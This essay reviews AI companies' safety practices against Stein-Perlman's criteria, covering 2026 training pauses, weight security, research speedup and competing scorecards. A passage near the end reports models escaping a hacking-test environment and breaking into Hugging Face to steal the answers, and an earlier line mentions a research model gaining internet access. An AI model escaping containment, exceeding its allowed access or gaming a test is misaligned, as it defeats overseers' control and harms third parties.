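This would not have surprised Stein-Perlman. He had pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. That year he also noted with regret that Anthropic had deleted a commitment to specify part of its safety case for models that could automate AI research.

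But companies did pause in 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

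These are real sacrifices, and Anthropic made them without waiting for its competitors. But the pauses were not if-then planning, because the companies chose when to stop and for how long. Outsiders could not have predicted the pauses from a published threshold and have no basis for expecting the next one. Anthropic's delay may also have little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

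### Security and the speed of research

Stein-Perlman's deadline for companies to have the option of extreme security is the start of 2027, a few weeks away. No company appears to have shown that it could stop the best state attackers, or be ready to do so within three months.

In mid-2025 Stein-Perlman found that companies were not planning for the Level 5 security on RAND's scale that he thought powerful AI needed. Their published policies aimed at Levels 3 to 4. Anthropic was a partial exception, since it said it would eventually protect its weights against state-level attackers, but it had not yet worked out how. The standard it said it had already met did not cover some insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Stein-Perlman considered the exception for insiders a large gap because outside attackers can often take over an insider's account. Thiergart agreed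 that companies were not on track to have the option of Level 5. Even Google, which many people regard as a leader in security, had lost more than 500 documents on chip design to an engineer who walked out with them.

Amodei has since given security as one reason for the training delay, which suggests that Anthropic did not consider its protection good enough for the next model. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, mainly to contain the models, though this probably also makes remote theft harder. Outsiders cannot judge from either measure how well the company would withstand an attack by a determined state. The SL5 Task Force's standard might one day provide a test, but it was still a first draft in 2026.

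How late this is depends on how much AI is speeding up research. Stein-Perlman called for outside auditors once AI could triple the rate of research and development. In 2025 he estimated that tripling the rate would require AI as useful as making every employee work ten times faster, because progress also depends on computing power, which faster employees do not supply.

Anthropic's safety policy at the time included a way to measure such a speedup. Anthropic estimated that the "effective compute" behind the best models, which accounts for both computing power and better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to early 2024. Two years' progress in one would therefore be growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, and Anthropic set its highest threshold for AI research at that level. By the same method, three years' progress in one would be growth of about 43,000-fold.

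The companies' own reports from autumn 2026 do not show that any company has reached this point. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. This unevenness limits the overall gain. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go about 1.9 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, since AI also helps people with tasks it cannot finish, or lower, since people have to check its work.

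Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speedup in its AI progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, the company's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the gains came very late in the year or Kavukcuoglu was counting improvements that the company's measure of progress does not capture.

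Companies have an interest in how much outsiders think AI is speeding up their research, because a high figure would strengthen the case for stricter safeguards and a low one might disappoint investors. It therefore helps that METR has published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026.

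## Objections to the list and the replies

Most people who publicly criticised Stein-Perlman's criteria shared his worry about extreme risks from AI. They disagreed with him about which company actions affect those risks and how well an outsider can measure them.

### Whether the scorecard measured the right things

The most detailed criticism of the 2024 scorecard came from a commenter posting as Dan H. He is apparently Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, since he wrote as one of the people behind SB 1047, a California AI safety bill the center co-sponsored.

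Dan H mainly objected that Stein-Perlman said he was covering extreme risks but mostly measured preparation for rogue AI. Under risk assessment, biological catastrophe seemed to have a lower priority than scheming. Under training, a company earned twice as many points for having someone work on supervising advanced AI as for red-teaming, even if it never used that work on the models it released. He thought two other categories also rewarded much the same research.

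Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful, but on this point he later moved the other way and gave scheming its own category. Because scheming is scored separately, readers can see how much the emphasis matters. It lowers the companies' scores substantially, but Anthropic leads either way. Without the scheming category, the July 2025 scores would have been about 34% for Anthropic, 24% for Google DeepMind and 21% for OpenAI, instead of 27%, 21% and 17%.

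Dan H also thought the scorecard undervalued established companies. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he said Google had much more experience protecting assets than OpenAI or Anthropic, and that its staff, for example, used physical security keys, which staff elsewhere did not reliably do. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but could not find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture it. In 2025 Google DeepMind got the highest score for extreme security, but it led Anthropic by only 5% to 3%.

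Governance was a similar case. Dan H argued that large, old companies have procedures that stop their leaders from acting alone, and he complained that Stein-Perlman gave no points for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. The 2025 scorecard dropped the governance category instead of correcting it.

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, have since scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on both of the things he mentioned (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). Only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. For governance overall, Anthropic got 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 24% and Google DeepMind 11%. This is evidence against Dan H's view, but it isn't strong, because the researchers read only the frameworks. Microsoft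 would get no credit for a good audit committee that its framework didn't mention.

A commenter called Linch made what seems a better case for the established companies. AI is one of Google's many sources of revenue, and Google DeepMind's employees hold shares in its parent company, Alphabet. They therefore have less money at stake in AI than employees of OpenAI or Anthropic, a difference that no framework would show.

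Dan H was less consistent about promises. He objected to Stein-Perlman giving points for voluntary commitments ("read: easily breakable"), yet he wanted OpenAI to get credit for promising 20% of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligence. Stein-Perlman replied that the promise covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, which might be quite little by 2027. Dan H answered that he had heard OpenAI employees complain that the team doing this research, Superalignment, had too much computing power. OpenAI soon dissolved the team, and Stein-Perlman later wrote that it had never received the promised share.

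His objection about lobbying had more effect. He thought that companies' behaviour over SB 1047 probably distinguished good companies from bad ones better than most of the criteria did. Stein-Perlman said he would link to a good account of the subject if one existed, and eventually compiled one himself, but left it out of the scores. According to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic was neutral on the final version, and xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, endorsed it.

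Another commenter objected that the 2024 criteria required some safeguards too early. A company could meet the first deployment criterion by naming a test result that would make it stop releasing model weights. The remaining deployment criteria required safeguards, such as checking customers' identities, that a company cannot enforce once anyone can download the model. The commenter thought a company should get the points if it had a credible plan to introduce these safeguards once its models were powerful.

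Stein-Perlman agreed, though he said the change would not affect any company's score at the time. The change also makes Dan H's complaint about breakable promises worse, because a plan is a promise too. The commenter saw this problem and said that plans should earn nothing for security, where a company should have to demonstrate its protection. A company could partly do so by showing that well-funded professional hackers had failed to break into a server for running models. The very low marks for extreme security in 2025 suggest that Stein-Perlman gave little credit for good intentions.

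A reader of the written list objected that its security advice doesn't cover the discovery of a far more efficient training method. If a researcher found a way to make training a million times more efficient, a few thousand dollars would buy a model as good as the company's best. Losing the method would then be more dangerous than losing the weights, which Stein-Perlman puts first. The reader wanted companies to decide in advance whom the researcher should tell and how to isolate the people who already know. A single improvement of that size seems very unlikely, but such a plan would take little effort and would fit Stein-Perlman's own preference for if-then planning.

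### How much a responsible company should disclose

Another commenter on the written list wanted far more transparency. The commenter said companies should publish forecasts of when their models will gain particular capabilities, report dangerous capabilities, set up whistleblowing channels for staff, and share their if-then and shutdown plans with the government. The commenter could not think of any transparency requirement that a company shouldn't adopt on its own, and thought the burden would be small because companies would collect much of the information anyway and interviews with officials would take little time.

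Stein-Perlman mostly agreed as things stood in 2024, and said that the more he mistrusts a company, the more he likes transparency. But he added that a company that knows it is reliably responsible does not need to disclose more to be safe, and that some kinds of disclosure have drawbacks. He concluded that the more responsible a company seems, the more sympathetic people should be if it says it has thought hard and decided against disclosing more on its own.

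The commenter asked Stein-Perlman and Greenblatt what these costs were. The answer in the thread was that they depend on the kind of disclosure:

- Briefing one government body takes little staff time and is probably good. But officials who understand what AI can do might react in ways the company dislikes, for instance by merging companies into a national programme to advance AI faster.
- Whistleblowing rules strong enough to matter could leak confidential information. Purely internal rules avoid this but put almost no pressure on the company as a whole.
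- Talking publicly about threats can damage a company's reputation.
- Outside inspectors whom the company does not control may disagree with it about safety and cause trouble later.

Several of these would burden the company but not the public, and the last is close to the purpose of an inspection. Leaks are a more serious objection because they could help competitors or thieves.

The weak point in Stein-Perlman's argument is that outsiders can see only whether a company *seems* responsible. Stelling and colleagues note that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company that publishes little from a careless one that writes good policies. Anthropic scored highest on both of Stein-Perlman's scorecards, yet in 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause. A company can also misjudge how responsible it is.

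The independent auditors that the written list asks for would remove much of the disagreement, since they can publish their conclusions without revealing a company's secrets. But they are a poor substitute for whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which an auditor who only read the policy would have missed.

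### Whether company practices matter most

In July 2025 Stein-Perlman criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4, plausibly the most capable model available, without testing it for dangerous capabilities. xAI had also missed its own three-month deadline for updating its draft safety framework. A commenter agreed that missing the deadline was bad but thought Stein-Perlman was judging xAI by the wrong criteria.

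The commenter believed that current models are safe whatever a company does, and that nothing a current AI company might plausibly do would make it safe to build systems much smarter than people. On this view, a company can help mainly by making it less likely that anyone builds such systems soon. It could do this by speaking openly about catastrophe, calling for real regulation, or using its AI to help people coordinate on not building superintelligence. The commenter thought that safety frameworks achieve little and that many were written to confuse people about the risks.

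Stein-Perlman replied that most of a company's effect on the chance of catastrophe comes from how well it prepares for when its models are dangerous. He doubted that one more company could change regulation enough to make its lobbying the key question. He was also pessimistic about frameworks but found them informative. A company that plans to respond to a dangerous result by lowering its score on biology tests is probably thinking less seriously than one that plans to check whether its safeguards can withstand an attack.

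Stein-Perlman then said the crux of their disagreement was the commenter's belief that no plausible company action could make much smarter systems safe. He didn't share that belief, so he cared about small differences in preparation. The commenter agreed that this was the crux and admitted some doubt about the belief. The only company practice the commenter thought might help was control of scheming models.

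Later evidence supports the commenter's low opinion of frameworks. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and that the final framework, published the month after the model's release, no longer contained them. They conclude that frameworks are currently more useful for a company's own work on risk than for holding it to account. Axios concluded more broadly from the weakened promises of 2026 that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

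The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. Stein-Perlman thought the state bills of 2025 were too weak to matter much, although he deferred to experts who were more hopeful. If he was right, even companies that supported the bills did little good by it. But people in the industry evidently think they can influence policy, since one political fund that involved OpenAI executives announced in 2025 that it had more than $100 million. Public statements are a poor guide to what companies do here. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive all said they could support a slowdown or pause, but the Future of Life Institute points out that this was only if companies in several countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

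An incident in mid-2026 bears more directly on the crux. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models escaped from the test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers. Stein-Perlman took this as evidence that people cannot yet reliably steer AI. He also expected existing safeguards to prevent such incidents when a company cares enough to use them, and OpenAI had turned some of them off for the test. So company practices can matter a great deal for models of this strength, contrary to the commenter's view that they make little difference today. But the incident does not show that the same practices would contain a much smarter model, and Stein-Perlman thought it quite possible that they would not.

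The two positions are closer on security than they look. Stein-Perlman argued again in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* that theft of model weights makes it hard for a company to slow down. The same problem would face a government that wants to stop everyone from building superintelligence, so someone who puts all their hope in regulation should still want companies to protect their weights. Companies' frameworks are also starting to matter more because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

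### What a score of 50% means

When Stein-Perlman announced the 2025 scorecard, one reader called it silly to give scores based on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Nobody in the thread defined them. Stein-Perlman endorses the site's words more than its numbers, but told another reader that the numbers were "much better than nothing" and conveyed a lot of real information. One of the site's designers said that the scores help people find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

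A score of 50% means that a company has earned half of the available points after weighting, not that it is halfway to being safe. A commenter warned in 2024 that a company could come first and still pose an unacceptable risk.

The numbers are more useful for comparing companies, provided the order doesn't depend too much on Stein-Perlman's weights. In AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scores, it mostly doesn't. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would score about 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. If safety research, where Google DeepMind does well, were left out and the other weights kept in proportion, its lead over OpenAI would shrink to about 15.3% against 14.2%. Leaving out planning as well would put OpenAI ahead, by 15.3% to 14.5%. OpenAI would also overtake Google DeepMind if sharing information about risks counted for about 23% of the total instead of 8%.

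Anthropic's first place is safer, except that Google DeepMind leads on the four categories about preparing for more dangerous models, which are scheming, misuse, extreme security and planning. Stein-Perlman thinks this preparation accounts for most of a company's effect on risk. With his weights, Google DeepMind scores 8.5% on the four categories together, Anthropic 6.4% and OpenAI 2%. These scores are so low that a few new measures at any of the three companies could change the order.

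Two other gradings provide a further check. In one, Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. A score of 50% on a criterion means that the framework addresses it moderately well but with important gaps. They expected low scores because they took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%.

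The Future of Life Institute's latest index, published in July 2026, uses 37 indicators. Some cover military use and harms that AI is already causing, which Stein-Perlman did not score. Reviewers decide how to weigh the indicators within each area, and the institute averages their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.

| Company | AI Lab Watch, September 2025 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
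|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 18% | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 5% | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 4% | 16% | 0.65 (F) |

All three gradings put Anthropic first and xAI last among these five companies. They differ on second place, which was also the least stable result in the reweighting. Only Stein-Perlman puts Google DeepMind above OpenAI. Meta scores much higher with Stelling and colleagues because they credit written commitments, whether or not the company keeps them or sets sensible thresholds. Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring in some detail, while Google DeepMind's more often uses wording that lets the company decide later.

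The agreement among the three assessments is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers evidence from SaferAI about safety frameworks and from AI Lab Watch about safety research, although the reviewers did their own grading. All three assessments also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Its index therefore leaves out the first practice on Stein-Perlman's list.
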